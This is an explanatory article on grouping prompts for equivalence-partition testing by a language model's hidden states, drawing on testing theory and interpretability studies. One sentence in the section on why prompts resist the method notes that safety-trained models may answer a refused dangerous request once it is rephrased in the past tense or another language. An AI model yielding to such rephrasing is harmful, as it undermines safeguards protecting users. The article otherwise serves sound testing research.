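# Grouping Prompts for Testing by a Language Model's Internal Representations

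## Equivalence classes in testing and the vectors inside a language model

Equivalence partitioning is a software testing technique in which the tester divides a program's possible inputs into equivalence classes, sets whose members the tester treats as interchangeable, and tries only a few members of each. Testers use it because almost every program accepts too many inputs to try them all. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, accepts any text, so its testers need some way to let a few prompts stand for many. Grouping prompts by their wording is unreliable because two requests can share nearly all their words and deserve opposite replies. Researchers have therefore looked for a better basis in the numbers that a model computes while it processes a prompt. Most of their evidence comes from open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone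 can download) with 7 to 20 billion parameters.

### Classes of inputs

An insurance form might have a field for the applicant's age that should accept only whole numbers from 18 to 65. A tester could divide the possible entries into four classes: whole numbers below 18, those from 18 to 65, those above 65, and entries that are not whole numbers. The tester could then try one entry from each class, such as 10, 40, 70 and "abc". If the form accepts 40, the tester assumes that it would also accept 41 and 63.

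The method depends on that assumption. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, call a class homogeneous if its members either all make the program succeed or all make it fail. Even the age field can violate this condition. Suppose the programmer wrote "greater than 18" where the rule says "18 or greater". The form then rejects applicants who are exactly 18, but the test with 40 still passes, so the fault goes undetected. Testers guard against this mistake by adding values at the edges of each class (here 17, 18, 65 and 66), which is called boundary value analysis.

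The international standard for test techniques, ISO/IEC/IEEE (2021), defines an equivalence class as a class of inputs or outputs "expected to be treated similarly by the test item". This expectation normally comes from the specification, and the definition doesn't guarantee that the program meets it. A draft of the same standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE (2020), describes a procedure in which the tester identifies classes for valid and invalid inputs, then derives tests until every class has at least one. Invalid classes usually get a test each, because one invalid value can mask how the program handles another. The number of tests depends on how the tester divides the inputs. For a field meant for lowercase letters, one tester might put all invalid entries into a single class, while another separates integers, capitals, symbols and control characters and ends up with several times as many tests.

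Safety-critical industries also rely on equivalence partitioning. Part 6 of the standard ISO 26262 (ISO, 2018) sets requirements for developing road vehicle software, which vary with a component's safety integrity level. De Luca, De Angelis and colleagues (2026) report in *Inferring Equivalence Classes from Legacy Undocumented Embedded Binaries for ISO 26262-Compliant Testing* that part 6 calls for equivalence partitioning at the high levels, but that engineers often struggle to comply because old firmware lacks a reliable specification. Twelve practitioners at the chipmaker Micron told them that the input spaces were large and that nobody had written down the expected outputs.

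They therefore recovered the classes from the compiled program. They used symbolic execution, which runs a program on symbols instead of concrete numbers and records the conditions that lead to each path through the code. They then merged all paths with the same observable effect into one class. One of their example functions takes a number from 0 to 65,535 and writes 1 if the number is above 1,344, 2 if it is between 540 and 688, and 3 otherwise. The class for output 3 therefore consists of two separate ranges, 0 to 539 and 689 to 1,344, so 539 is in the same class as 689 but not 540. Even for plain numbers, the distance between inputs can be misleading, because their class depends on how the program handles them.

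### When partitioning beats random choice

Drawing up classes takes work, so testing with them should find more failures than the same number of tests picked at random. Whether it does depends heavily on where the failures lie.

Suppose 10 of a program's 1,000 possible inputs cause a failure, and we can run two tests. A random test misses these inputs with probability 0.99, so two independent random tests both miss them with probability 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801. Random testing therefore finds a failure about 2% of the time. In general, with a failure rate θ and n random tests, the chance of finding at least one failure is 1 − (1 − θ)^n. If the inputs are partitioned into classes, and class i has failure rate θᵢ and gets nᵢ tests, the chance is 1 minus the product of (1 − θᵢ)^nᵢ over all classes. The table applies these formulas to several ways of dividing the same 1,000 inputs, with one test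 in each class.

| Sizes of the two classes | Failing inputs in each | Chance of finding a failure |
|---|---|---|
| No classes (random choice) | 10 overall | 1.99% |
| 10 and 990 | 10 and 0 | 100% |
| 10 and 990 | 0 and 10 | 1.01% |
| 500 and 500 | 10 and 0 | 2.00% |
| 500 and 500 | 5 and 5 | 1.99% |

A partition that isolates the 10 failing inputs guarantees that testing finds a failure. A partition that isolates 10 harmless inputs, leaving all the failures among the other 990, does about half as well as no partition because half the budget is spent on inputs that cannot fail.

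Weyuker and Jeng (1991), in *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, derived the conditions that determine which of these cases applies. According to Chen, Tse and Yu (2001), in *Proportional sampling strategy*, this was the first formal analysis of the question. One of the conditions requires no knowledge of where the failures are. If all classes have the same size and get the same number of tests, partitioning does at least as well as random choice. The last two rows of the table satisfy this condition and show how small the advantage over random choice may be.

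Later work relaxed the requirement that classes be equal in size. Chen and colleagues explain that it is enough to give each class tests in proportion to its size. For classes of 990 and 10 inputs, this means 99 tests in the large class for every one in the small class. If all the failures are in the large class, 100 tests divided this way find a failure 63.4% of the time, the same as 100 random tests to one decimal place. Proportional sampling protects against a bad partition, but it gains little over random testing when the partition is uninformative.

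The bigger gains come from testing more densely where failures are more common. Chan, Chen and Tse (1997) report in *On the Effectiveness of Test Case Allocation Schemes in Partition Testing* that partitioning matches or beats random choice whenever classes with higher failure rates also have a larger share of their members tested. The tester needs only a rough ranking of the classes by failure rate, which a record of past failures may supply.

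Hamlet and Taylor came to a similar view by simulation. They varied the settings of a 1984 study by Duran and Ntafos, in which partitioning had barely outperformed random testing, and the result mostly held. In one setting, each of 25 classes had a 2% chance of failing on almost every input and otherwise failed on fewer than 5% of its inputs. Partitioning found a failure with probability 0.75 and random testing with probability 0.66. Across their variations on this model, random testing was always at least 80% as effective as partitioning. A modest number of extra random tests could usually make up the difference.

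Hamlet and Taylor also tested how much homogeneity within classes matters. In a model with many small classes that random tests seldom hit, they first kept the failure rates of the bad classes above 0.9, then let them range down to 0.2. The effectiveness of partitioning fell by at most 22%. They conclude that a few classes with failure rates far above the average are more useful than many nearly homogeneous classes with unremarkable rates. To help a tester, a method that groups prompts must therefore produce some clusters where failures are concentrated, and well-separated clusters alone don't show that it does.

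Anyone who already knows the failures can draw a partition that isolates them perfectly. Hamlet and Taylor compare this to an archer who shoots first and then paints the target around the arrow. A fair test therefore fixes the classes using one set of prompts and looks for failures in another.

Passing every test in a partition is also limited evidence that a program is reliable. Hamlet and Taylor estimate that one successful test in each of 100 classes gives high confidence only that the program fails less than about once in 25 uses. That failure rate would be too high for a chatbot with millions of users. Being 99% confident that a program fails less than once in a million uses would take about 4.6 million successful tests, drawn at random from real use.

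### Why prompts resist the method

The standards assume conventional programs, which language models are not. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) reviewed the 75 software techniques in the edition of the car standard then in force and found them clearly biased toward conventional languages such as C and Java. It suggested stating the requirements by the intent of each technique, so that they could carry over to machine learning. The intent of equivalence partitioning, to let a few tests stand for many inputs, carries over easily enough, but the classes are harder to carry over.

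Ages are ordered, so a tester can define a class of ages as a range and test the values just past its edges. This doesn't work for prompts, because they have no such order and there is no way to say which request lies halfway between a recipe and a legal question. Prompts can also be worded in many ways. If ten words in a request each have three acceptable choices, the request has 3^10, or 59,049, versions, not counting those that reorder clauses or use another language.

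A prompt's wording is a poor guide to how the model should respond. "How do I kill a Python process?" asks how to stop a computer program, but replacing "process" with "programmer" turns it into a request for help with murder. "What's the command to stop a running script?" shares almost no words with the original question but asks for nearly the same thing. A class based on meaning can also contain both passes and failures, because a safety-trained model may refuse a dangerous request and then answer it when someone puts it in the past tense or in another language.

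Recovering the classes from the code, as De Luca and colleagues did for firmware, doesn't help much for a language model. The branches in a conventional program divide its inputs into groups. An ordinary language model has almost no branches to follow, because it performs the same sequence of multiplications and additions on every prompt of a given length, and only the numbers differ. Some models do send different tokens through different sub-networks, but that routing wasn't designed to match the requirements a tester cares about.

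There are also two statistical difficulties. First, chat models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can pass once and fail the next time, and the result of a test is a pass rate. Second, the comparison with random testing requires a way to draw inputs at random, but picking evenly from all prompts has no meaning, unlike picking evenly from 1,000 numbers. The natural substitute is a sample of real use. Chen and colleagues point out that, for software generally, such a sample is often unavailable for a new product, and patterns of use change as people use it.

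That leaves three candidate bases for classes of prompts:

- **Text features.** The tester groups prompts by their words, their length, or a vector from a separate embedding model (a program that turns text into numbers so that similar texts get similar numbers). This is cheap and works on any model, including one that the tester can reach only through a website.
- **Meaning as judged from outside.** People, or another language model, decide which prompts ask for the same thing. The resulting classes match the way specifications are written, but the model under test may not treat all their members alike.
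- **The model's hidden states.** The tester groups prompts by the vectors that the model under test computes for them. These come from the very system whose behavior is in question, which is the attraction. Reading them requires access to the model's internals.

Grouping prompts by their hidden states produces what software testers call a structural partition, which is based on how the program works rather than on its specification. Experiments are needed to determine whether hidden states predict failures better than the prompt text does.

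### One request inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes text as a sequence of vectors. For example, a user might ask an open-weight chat model of about 8 billion parameters, "How do I kill a Python process?" A model of that size commonly has 32 layers and uses vectors of 4,096 numbers.

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. This request becomes eight tokens, counting the question mark. The chat software then wraps them in a chat template, a set of special tokens that mark where the user's turn begins and ends and where the assistant's turn begins. If the template adds five tokens before the request and five after it, the total is 18. The user doesn't see the added tokens, but the model processes them the same way it processes the words.

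Each token starts out as a vector that the model looks up in a table, so "kill" begins with the same numbers here as in a crime novel. The vectors then go through the 32 layers in order. In each layer, an attention step adds to each vector a weighted mix of information from that token and the tokens before it, and a feed-forward step transforms each vector separately and adds the result. A token's hidden state at a given layer is the vector that layer outputs for it. With 18 tokens and 32 layers, this short request produces 576 hidden states, or about 2.4 million numbers.

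A tester who wants one vector per prompt has to choose which hidden state to use. Information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the hidden state at "kill" can't reflect the words "Python process" that come after it. At every layer, it is identical for the question about the process and the one about the programmer. The states at the question mark and at the template tokens after it can reflect the whole request, and the template tokens are also closer to the reply. Researchers therefore usually state the token position, which is the place in the prompt where they read the hidden state. Two common choices are the end of the request and the last template token before the reply.

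The choice of layer also affects the grouping. Hidden states in the early layers closely reflect the individual words, while those in the last layers increasingly reflect the model's prediction of the next word. In the middle layers, differently worded versions of a request tend to have similar hidden states.

The reply begins at the last template token. The model converts that position's final hidden state into a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token. The first token might be "You" or "To" for the question about the process, and "I" for the question about the programmer, as the start of "I can't help with that." The model appends the chosen token to the sequence, computes its hidden states and repeats these steps until it produces a token that ends the turn.

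Text before the request, such as a company's standing instructions to its chatbot, affects every hidden state that comes after it. A tester comparing prompts should therefore keep the template and those instructions fixed. Otherwise, two vectors may differ for reasons unrelated to the requests.

### Tools for comparing and changing hidden states

The usual measure of closeness between two hidden states is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. It is calculated by multiplying the vectors number by number, adding up the products and dividing the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) point the same way and score 1. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) are at right angles and score 0. The hidden states of unrelated prompts can score high because they share a large common component, so a score of 0.9 means little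 unless the tester knows what unrelated prompts score at the same layer and position.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of a prompt from its hidden states, such as whether the prompt is in French. The researcher labels a set of prompts, collects their hidden states and fits the classifier to the labels. If the classifier also works on new prompts, the hidden states contain the information in a form it can extract. Accuracy on the prompts used for fitting shows almost nothing, because with 4,096 numbers per prompt and only a few hundred prompts, even a linear classifier can usually fit random labels.

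A direction is a vector that represents a difference between two groups of prompts. The simplest way to compute one is to average the hidden states of each group and subtract one average from the other. Other prompts can then be scored by how far their hidden states lie along this direction. The tester can use these scores to sort prompts, which otherwise have no numerical order.

Probes and directions can pick up a property that is encoded in the model's hidden states but doesn't affect its output. To test for this with steering, a researcher adds a multiple of a direction to the hidden states while the model processes a prompt, and checks whether the reply changes. If adding a "French" direction makes the model answer English questions in French, that direction affects behavior. The researcher has to choose the multiple carefully, because a large enough multiple of almost any direction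 will turn the output into nonsense.

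## How paraphrases and translations come together in the middle layers

Grouping prompts by their hidden states makes sense only if a model computes similar vectors for requests that mean the same thing. Experiments with paraphrases and translations show that models largely do this in their middle layers, although the strength of the effect and the depth at which it peaks vary by model. The vectors also contain a lot of information about grammar, which testers usually want to ignore, and even more information that researchers have not yet identified.

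### Sentences matched by meaning or by grammar

Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, measured meaning and grammar separately. They gave each of about 2,000 English sentences, six to ten words long, two partners. One partner has the same grammar but an unrelated meaning, such as "A clever fox hid behind a bush" for "The weary traveler stopped at an inn". These two sentences share one of the set's 96 templates, each of which is a fixed sequence of parts of speech. The other partner is a paraphrase with different grammar, such as "The rules must be followed with care" for "We must carefully observe the rules".

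Chatbots wrote the sentences, and the researchers discarded paraphrases that reused too many of the original's words. Chatbots also translated every sentence into Arabic, Chinese, German, Italian, Spanish and Turkish, and fluent speakers checked at least 50 translations in each language.

The researchers ran all the sentences through DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters, and repeated the main tests on two smaller models, Qwen2-7b and Gemma3-12b. To get one vector per sentence, they either averaged the hidden states of its last few tokens or concatenated them into one longer vector. Unlike averaging, concatenation preserves the order of the tokens.

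### Comparing neighborhoods

Instead of comparing raw cosine similarities, Acevedo and colleagues used a score that depends only on which sentences lie near each other:

similarity = 1 − (1/N²) × Σᵢ [ rᴮ(i, a(i)) + rᴬ(i, b(i)) ]

Here N is the number of sentences, A is the set of vectors for the originals, and B is the set for their paraphrases, numbered so that paraphrase 7 belongs to sentence 7. For each original i, a(i) is the number of the original closest to it. The researchers rank the paraphrases by their distance from paraphrase i, and rᴮ(i, a(i)) is the position of paraphrase a(i) in that ranking. For the other term, they do the same with the originals and paraphrases swapped.

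If two originals are nearest neighbors and their paraphrases are too, the rank is 1. When this holds for every sentence, the score is almost exactly 1. When the two sets are unrelated, the average rank is about N/2 and the score is 0. The researchers also got a score of 0 when they shuffled the pairs. With 2,000 sentences, a score of 0.7 corresponds to an average rank of 300, which is far better than chance, but many sentences could still have neighbors that don't match.

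The score also stays the same if every vector in one set shifts by the same amount. English and Spanish sentences could therefore occupy two separate regions with the same internal arrangement and still score 1. A clustering algorithm given both sets together would then split them by language. A high score shows that the model arranges meanings the same way in both sets, but a tester who wants a request and its translation in one cluster may first have to subtract each language's average vector from that language's sentence vectors.

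### The profile across layers

In DeepSeek-V3, the similarity between sentences and their paraphrases is low in the early layers, peaks in the central layers, and does not clearly drop until the last layer. This fits the shift from representing individual words in the early layers to predicting the next word at the end. Translations follow the same pattern, with slightly higher similarity than English paraphrases.

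Sentences with the same grammatical template, by contrast, scored above 0.7 at every layer when the researchers concatenated the token vectors. Averaging the vectors raised the score for paraphrases and lowered the score for shared templates, though the latter stayed above 0.4 at every layer. A tester who wants to group prompts by meaning should therefore do better with averaged vectors from the middle layers, although grammar will still affect the grouping.

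The best layer also depends on the model. Qwen2-7b resembles DeepSeek-V3, but in Gemma3-12b the similarity of paraphrases peaks much earlier and then falls to its lowest point in the network. A tester who always used the middle layer could miss the peak. It is safer to measure similarity at each layer on a few hundred known paraphrases before choosing a layer.

Code shows a similar pattern. *TokDrift* (2025) compared hidden states before and after edits that change how a tokenizer splits a program but not what the program does. The hidden states of the two versions were usually similar in the middle layers and less similar in the last layer. For some spacing changes, however, they remained dissimilar even in the middle layers.

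### Removing meaning and grammar from a vector

To find out what these similarities consist of, Acevedo and colleagues estimated which part of each vector represents meaning and which represents grammar. They estimated the meaning part by averaging the vectors of a sentence's six translations. Averaging should largely cancel out differences in vocabulary, word order and language, and leave what the translations have in common. They estimated the grammar part by averaging the vectors of at least five other sentences with the same template, whose meanings should cancel out in the same way.

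They then removed each component from the sentence's own vector. If X is the sentence vector and T is the average, the result is

X − (X·T / |T|²) × T

where X·T is the same sum of products as in cosine similarity and |T| is the length of T. For example, if X is (3, 4) and T is (2, 0), then X·T is 6 and |T|² is 4. The operation subtracts 1.5 × (2, 0) and leaves (0, 4), which is at right angles to T. Whatever X had in the direction of T is gone.

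Removing the meaning component sharply reduced the similarity between paraphrases, especially in the central layers. Removing an unrelated sentence's meaning component reduced it less, so the averages capture something specific to each sentence. Removing the meaning component barely changed the similarity between sentences with the same grammar.

The researchers also ran a retrieval test, which is closer to what a tester needs. For each sentence, they ranked all the paraphrases by cosine similarity and counted how often the correct one was in the top three. Random guessing would succeed less than 0.2% of the time. The table shows the result at the best layer in each case.

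| Component removed | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen2-7b | Gemma3-12b |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 91% | 55% |
| The sentence's meaning | 66% | 66% | 42% |
| An unrelated sentence's meaning | 83% | 88% | 53% |
| The sentence's grammar | 90% | 92% | 64% |
| An unrelated template's grammar | 85% | 90% | 54% |

Gemma3-12b failed to place the right paraphrase in the top three for almost half of the sentences, so strong convergence in one model doesn't guarantee it in another. The figures also don't show how much the hidden states add beyond the text. A sentence and its paraphrase could still share up to 65% of their words, so a baseline that counted shared words would presumably find many of the pairs too.

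Removing grammar improved retrieval in all three models, by 1 to 9 percentage points. These are single runs, so the smallest gain may be noise, but the step takes little effort and testers could copy it. It requires several prompts that share a template, and test suites that fill blanks in fixed sentences already have these.

Oddly, removing grammar also lowered the neighborhood score for paraphrases. Acevedo and colleagues suggest that this removes some information that matters to meaning, such as a noun's position relative to the verb. Another possible reason is that the chatbot often rewrote sentences of one template in the same way, for example by making them all passive. Originals that were neighbors because of their grammar would then have paraphrases that were neighbors for the same reason, and removing the grammar would remove this agreement.

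### What clusters may form around

Meaning and grammar together account for at most about 40% of the squared length of a sentence vector, a share they reach only in the central layers. The researchers first subtracted the average of all the vectors, so this figure leaves out what every sentence has in common. Part of the unexplained remainder is probably meaning and grammar that simple averages miss, and part may be other information, such as knowledge about the things the sentence mentions.

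A clustering algorithm uses the whole distance between two vectors and gives no extra weight to the part that represents what the user is asking for. "How do I kill a Python process?" and "How do I bake a chocolate cake?" have nearly the same grammar, so an algorithm might group them together and put "What's the command to stop a running script?" in another cluster. It might also group prompts by tone or by some property that no one has named. A tester therefore has to check what the prompts in each cluster have in common.

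The risk may be greater with lightly trained models. Acevedo and colleagues examined versions of Pythia-6.9b saved during its training. Very early on, the grammar component made up as much as half of the squared length. The meaning component grew gradually and became prominent only later.

### Longer sentences, other languages and other models

An earlier study, *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations* (Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues, 2025), used longer and more natural text. It paired sentences of 40 to 80 tokens from novels with their translations between English and six other European languages, using 1,000 to 3,000 pairs for each language. In DeepSeek-V3, the central layers again gave the best match for all six, though the match was weaker for Hungarian.

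Their measure, the information imbalance, scores each direction separately because the two can differ, just as a number determines its square but the square doesn't determine the number's sign. To measure how well English predicts Italian, the researchers find each English sentence's nearest English neighbor, then rank that neighbor's Italian translation by its distance from the original sentence's translation. They average these ranks and scale the result so that 0 means perfect prediction and 1 means none. The similarity score in the 2026 study is 1 minus the average of the two directions' scores.

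English and Italian vectors predict each other equally well around the middle of the network, where the match is best. In the last quarter, the English vectors predict the Italian ones better than the reverse, and the other languages show the same overall pattern. A tester who forms classes from late layers may therefore get different results depending on whether the groups come from the English prompts or the translations. This should matter less in the middle layers.

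The researchers also gave the same English sentences to DeepSeek-V3 and to Llama3-8b, a model with 8 billion parameters. The two models' vectors predicted each other equally well until about halfway through the networks. After that, DeepSeek-V3's vectors predicted Llama3-8b's far better than the reverse. The match between translations also improved with model size, from the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to Llama3-8b to DeepSeek-V3. Results from the largest models may therefore be too optimistic for the models of 7 to 20 billion parameters that most testing research uses.

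The match was also much better when Acevedo and colleagues averaged the last 20 tokens than when they used only the last one, which suggests that a sentence's meaning is spread over many tokens. They also measured what share of their nearest neighbors an English sentence and its Italian translation had in common. At the best layer, this was about 40% with averaging and about 10% with the last token alone. The researchers consider this measure too strict, because a neighbor that drops one place in the ranking can count as a miss. But clustering also depends on which points are close together, and a 10% overlap is a poor basis for it.

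These findings fit the platonic representation hypothesis, a 2024 proposal that models trained on very different data converge toward a shared representation of reality. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) attributes the layer profile to a hierarchy in which languages share the most abstract levels but differ in the lowest ones, such as vocabulary. It also notes that multilingual models keep language-specific information alongside the shared structure. So a prompt's language can influence which cluster the prompt falls into, even in the middle layers.

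### Whether the model uses the shared space

Similar vectors might still be a by-product of training with no effect on the reply. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) proposes that language models map different kinds of input, including languages, arithmetic and code, into one shared space and do much of their processing there. The name comes from a neuroscience theory that a hub in the brain combines information from regions specific to one sense, such as sight or hearing.

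They first confirmed that the space exists in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. For 5,260 English sentences with professional Chinese translations, they computed the cosine similarity of each pair at the last token and subtracted the average similarity of mismatched pairs. The remaining similarity was greatest in the middle layers of all four models they tested. Similarly, "5+3" was closer to "two plus six", which has the same value but shares no words or symbols with it, than to expressions with other values.

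Another experiment controlled for shared words. The researchers paired sentences such as "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake" with a formal description of who did what to whom. They then swapped the two names in the description, which makes it wrong without changing the words it contains. In most of the models, the sentence was closer to the correct description than to the swapped one. The exception was BLOOM, which they consider the weakest model and which did little better than chance. This is encouraging for testers because prompts with identical words can call for different replies.

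Wu and colleagues also used the logit lens to see which words the hidden states resemble. This technique applies the model's final scoring step to a hidden state from an earlier layer to show which token the model would produce if it stopped there. When Llama-3 processed Chinese text, its hidden states in layers 17 to 31 were closer to the English word for the next token than to the Chinese one. Baichuan-2, a model trained mainly on Chinese, showed the opposite pattern with English text.

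The researchers used steering to test whether the shared space affects the output. They subtracted the hidden state for "Bad" from the one for "Good" and added the difference to Llama-3's hidden states while it continued 1,000 Spanish and 1,000 Chinese texts. This made the continuations more positive, and adding the opposite vector made them more negative. Vectors from the English words worked about as well as those from their Spanish or Chinese equivalents, with little loss of fluency or relevance.

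The arithmetic experiment is more striking because the model had to adapt to the change. Given "4=1+", the model would normally write 3. The researchers added a vector made from English number words to lower the next number by one. At the best setting, the model wrote the lower number and then added the missing 1, as in "4=1+2+1", in more than 90% of 846 sums. In a test with program code, using the English words "start" and "end" led Llama-2 to write a function call with two arguments instead of one in up to 67% of 159 cases.

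Tezuka and Inoue (2025), in *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, looked for neurons (single units in a layer's feed-forward step) that move the hidden states of non-English sentences toward the shared space. They switched off the 1,000 most effective ones, about 0.2% of all neurons in Llama3-8B. For some languages, matching sentences then became almost as dissimilar as unrelated ones. On questions the model had previously answered fairly well, its average score fell from 0.64 to 0.15 in Italian and from 0.64 to 0.23 in Dutch. Switching off 1,000 random neurons from the same layers lowered the scores by at most 0.04.

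The drop was much smaller in Japanese and Korean, whose sentences don't fully converge with English ones even in the middle layers. The experiment can't fully separate damage to the shared space from general damage, because neurons chosen for their strong effect on hidden states may also be more important than random ones in other ways. Still, the experiment and the steering results together make it likely that the model uses the shared space.

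Models also share mechanisms for grammar across languages. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) tested four models in fifteen languages on three grammatical phenomena, including subject-verb agreement. Changing the structure responsible for a phenomenon in one language had similar effects in others. Clusters of translated prompts may therefore reflect shared grammar as well as meaning.

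### From sentences to instructions

The sentences in the 2026 study by Acevedo and colleagues have at most ten words, and none is a question or a command. Their length is probably less of a problem than the lack of instructions, because the sentences from novels were several times longer and produced a similar profile. An instruction changes what the model does with the rest of the prompt. For example, a user who pastes in a story might ask for its topic or its emotional tone, and the two requests call for different replies though the prompts are almost identical.

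In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) studied this situation in three language models of 2.7 to 8 billion parameters and three models that also accept images. One of their datasets contains 1,920 short stories that combine eight emotions with eight topics. They gave the models each story twice, once with the question "What topic is this text about?" and once with "What emotion does this text express?", and recorded the hidden state at the last token before the reply.

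In the early layers, changing the question hardly moved the hidden states. The squared distance between the two versions was 0.01% to 1% of the vector's squared length. This percentage grew with depth and reached 10% to 100% near the top. Averaged over all models and datasets, the texts or images also formed groups that matched the question better in the later layers, as measured by the silhouette score. This score runs from −1 to 1 and is high when given groups are compact and well separated.

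An equivalence class therefore has to consist of whole prompts. A story about a sad wedding may be grouped with other sad stories under one instruction and with other family stories under another. This difference is hard to find in early layers, where the vectors are nearly the same for both instructions.

The researchers also tested whether rewording an instruction has a similar effect. For Llama3-8B, they wrote three paraphrases of the question about emotion. For each paraphrase, they fitted a mathematical map that converts a story's hidden state under the topic question into its hidden state under the reworded emotion question. They then tested how well each map predicted new stories' hidden states under the original emotion question.

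The maps fitted to the paraphrases did almost as well as a map fitted to the original wording, except in the earliest layers. Rewording a question changed the hidden states little compared with asking a different question. A tester would want this, because prompts in one class should be closer to each other than to prompts that ask for something else. In LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a model that accepts images, the paraphrases of a question about artistic style reached this level of agreement only in the deeper layers.

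The evidence is limited. It covers one question in each of two models, with three paraphrases each. The maps describe a whole set of stories, so individual stories could still shift when the wording changes. The instructions were also short and harmless, while testers often care most about long prompts or requests that a model should refuse.

A model's internal representations may agree across paraphrased instructions even when its answers differ. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) tested Llama-3.2-3B on five wordings of a counting task whose correct answer was 10. The table compares the model's answers with the number that the logit lens finds in the hidden state just before layer 26, which the study identifies as the layer that writes the answer.

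| Wording of the instruction | Number before layer 26 | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 14 |
| "How many" | 10 | 10 |
| "Tally" | 8 | 10 |
| "List first" | 8 | 8 |
| "Simple" | 8 | 8 |

Grouping the five prompts by the internal number would produce two classes, each with a correct answer and at least one wrong one. The full hidden states might separate the prompts better, since the logit lens extracts only one number from a vector of several thousand. All five wordings ask for the same count, yet a tester who tried only one could have recorded either a pass or a failure for the whole class, depending on the wording.

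## Turning distances between hidden states into classes

Hidden states give a tester distances between prompts, but equivalence partitioning requires classes. A rule for deciding which prompts count as equivalent produces classes only if it is an equivalence relation, which means that it meets three conditions:

- It is reflexive: every prompt is equivalent to itself.
- It is symmetric: if A is equivalent to B, then B is equivalent to A.
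- It is transitive: if A is equivalent to B and B to C, then A is equivalent to C.

When all three hold, every prompt belongs to exactly one class. "Has the same number of words as" is an equivalence relation, but "shares a word with" is not, because "red car" shares a word with "car park" and "car park" shares one with "park bench", while "red car" and "park bench" share none.

### Exact equality puts every prompt in its own class

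The simplest rule makes two prompts equivalent if the model computes the same hidden state for both. On paper this meets all three conditions, but the resulting classes are useless. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that different prompts almost surely have different final hidden states at the last token. (A function that never gives two inputs the same output is injective.)

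The proof fixes two prompts and treats the squared distance between their hidden states as a function of the model's parameters. The operations in a transformer are smooth enough to make this function real-analytic, meaning that near any point it equals a convergent power series. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set that a random draw has probability zero of landing in. The researchers rule out the first case by constructing parameters that give the two prompts different hidden states. Since training starts from random parameters, the probability of a collision, where both prompts have the same hidden state, is zero at the start. The researchers also show that gradient descent, the standard training method, doesn't move the parameters into the set where collisions occur. Someone could still create a collision by hand, for instance by giving two tokens the same starting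 vector.

Computers round numbers, so Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions directly. They compared about 5 billion pairs from 100,000 prompts and found none. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between any two prompts was 0.001 in the first layer, 0.129 in the middle and 0.620 in the last. They also reconstructed 20-token prompts word for word from the hidden states of GPT-2 Small. So when paraphrases converge in the middle layers, their vectors get close but keep the details of the wording.

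A tester could merge nearby vectors by rounding them to a coarse grid. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) rounded the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct this way. No two prompts coincided when each number in a vector had 256 possible levels, but 1,713 pairs did with 16 levels, mostly in the deeper layers. That is few for a collection drawn from 100,000 texts. The grid lines also fall in arbitrary places, so two almost identical vectors can round to different points.

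The same prompt can produce different hidden states on different runs. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the total, and that order depends on the hardware and on how many prompts the machine processes together. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) found that this rounding caused a model to give different replies to the same prompt (*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*). A tester who requires hidden states to be exactly equal might therefore put the same prompt in two different classes if it runs on two machines.

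### A distance threshold breaks transitivity

Another rule makes two prompts equivalent if the distance between them is below some threshold, but this rule can fail to divide prompts into classes. Suppose three prompts lie at 0, 0.6 and 1.2 along some direction, and the threshold is 1. The middle prompt is equivalent to each of the outer two, so it would have to share a class with both. But the outer two are 1.2 apart, so they would have to be in separate classes.

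The tester could restore transitivity by also counting prompts as equivalent when a chain of close pairs connects them, as the single-linkage clustering algorithm does. However, a class can then contain prompts that are far apart. If 100 prompts lie in a straight line, each 0.6 from the next, they all end up in one class, although the first and last are 59.4 apart. Similarly, a series of small rewordings could put a harmless request in the same class as a dangerous one.

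### Clustering gives true classes with movable borders

Most clustering algorithms avoid such chains. The best known, k-means, starts with k points as provisional centers. It assigns each vector to its nearest center, moves each center to the average of its vectors, and repeats until nothing changes. Each prompt ends up with exactly one center, so the result is a partition. AcTracer, a method for choosing test prompts, also uses clustering.

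The borders between clusters are a problem because they depend on which other prompts are in the set. When the tester divides the prompts at 0, 0.6 and 1.2 into two clusters, the middle prompt fits equally well with either neighbor. If the tester adds a prompt at 1.3, the best division is {0, 0.6} and {1.2, 1.3}. If the tester adds one at −0.1 instead, it is {−0.1, 0} and {0.6, 1.2}. The middle prompt changes class although neither its wording nor the model has changed. With classes of ages, by contrast, 40 stays in the range from 18 to 65 whatever other ages the tester enters.

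Testers can limit the problem by computing the centers once, on a large and varied set of prompts, and assigning every later prompt to the nearest center. The borders between classes still depend on that original set.

Clustering settings don't always matter much. *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models* (2026) grouped the tokens in a model's vocabulary into 16,000 clusters to estimate how uncertain the model was. Changing the algorithm, the distance measure or the number of clusters had little effect on those estimates, except with single linkage. Groupings of whole prompts may be more sensitive to these settings, because prompts differ in more ways than single tokens do.

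### Choosing what to measure

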